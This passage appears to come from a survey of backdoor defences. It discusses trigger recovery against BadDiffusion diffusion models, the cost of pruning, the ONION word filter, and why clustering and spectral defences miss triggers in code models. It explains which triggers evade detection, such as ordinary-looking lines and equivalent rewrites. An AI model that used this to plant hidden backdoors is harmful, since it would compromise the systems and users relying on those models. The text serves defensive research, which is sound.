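Chou and colleagues tested whether a model backdoored with BadDiffusion would collapse towards the target image in the same way. The original procedure made training unstable, so they changed the optimiser and how they measured the disturbance. The table shows the mean squared error between the recovered image and the true target at a poisoning rate of 50%. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the disturbance.

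| Learning rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 0.0002 | 0.071 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 |

At the middle rate, the search came close to the target in round 3 but moved away from it in round 4. In a similar run at 5% poisoning, the recovered picture turned black. A real defender would have even more trouble, because Chou and colleagues could identify the best round only by comparing the output with the true target, which a defender would not have.

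Pruning can also harm the model. Wang and colleagues write in *Backdoor Sentinel* that pruning and retraining noticeably reduce a diffusion model's image quality. As a defence, fine-pruning helped in Rubel and colleagues' tests on code suggestions but not in Lu and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

### Source code and the ONION filter

ONION is a text filter that removes suspicious words before the input reaches the model. It deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to check whether the rest becomes more predictable. In "the film was zq excellent", deleting "zq" leaves a much more natural sentence, so ONION removes the word. The method relies on the trigger being out of place and on the text still reading naturally without it.

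Deleting a rare trigger word can make a request to a coding assistant more natural, but this approach suits source code poorly. In the dead-code line `int spare = 7;`, deleting only the name leaves `int = 7;`, which is less natural. OSeqL suits this trigger better because it removes whole lines. If the trigger is `i = i + 1`, every symbol is ordinary and necessary, so there is nothing to delete. Unusual names are also common in benign programs, and a filter that removed them could break the code.

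Ye and colleagues give related reasons why activation clustering and spectral signatures struggle with code. These methods capture the nested structure of programs poorly, the same task has many correct solutions, and a pattern that looks suspicious in one place can be normal in another. In their experiments, automated defences had detection rates that were, on average, more than 25% lower for equivalent rewriting than for inserted triggers such as dead code and altered names.
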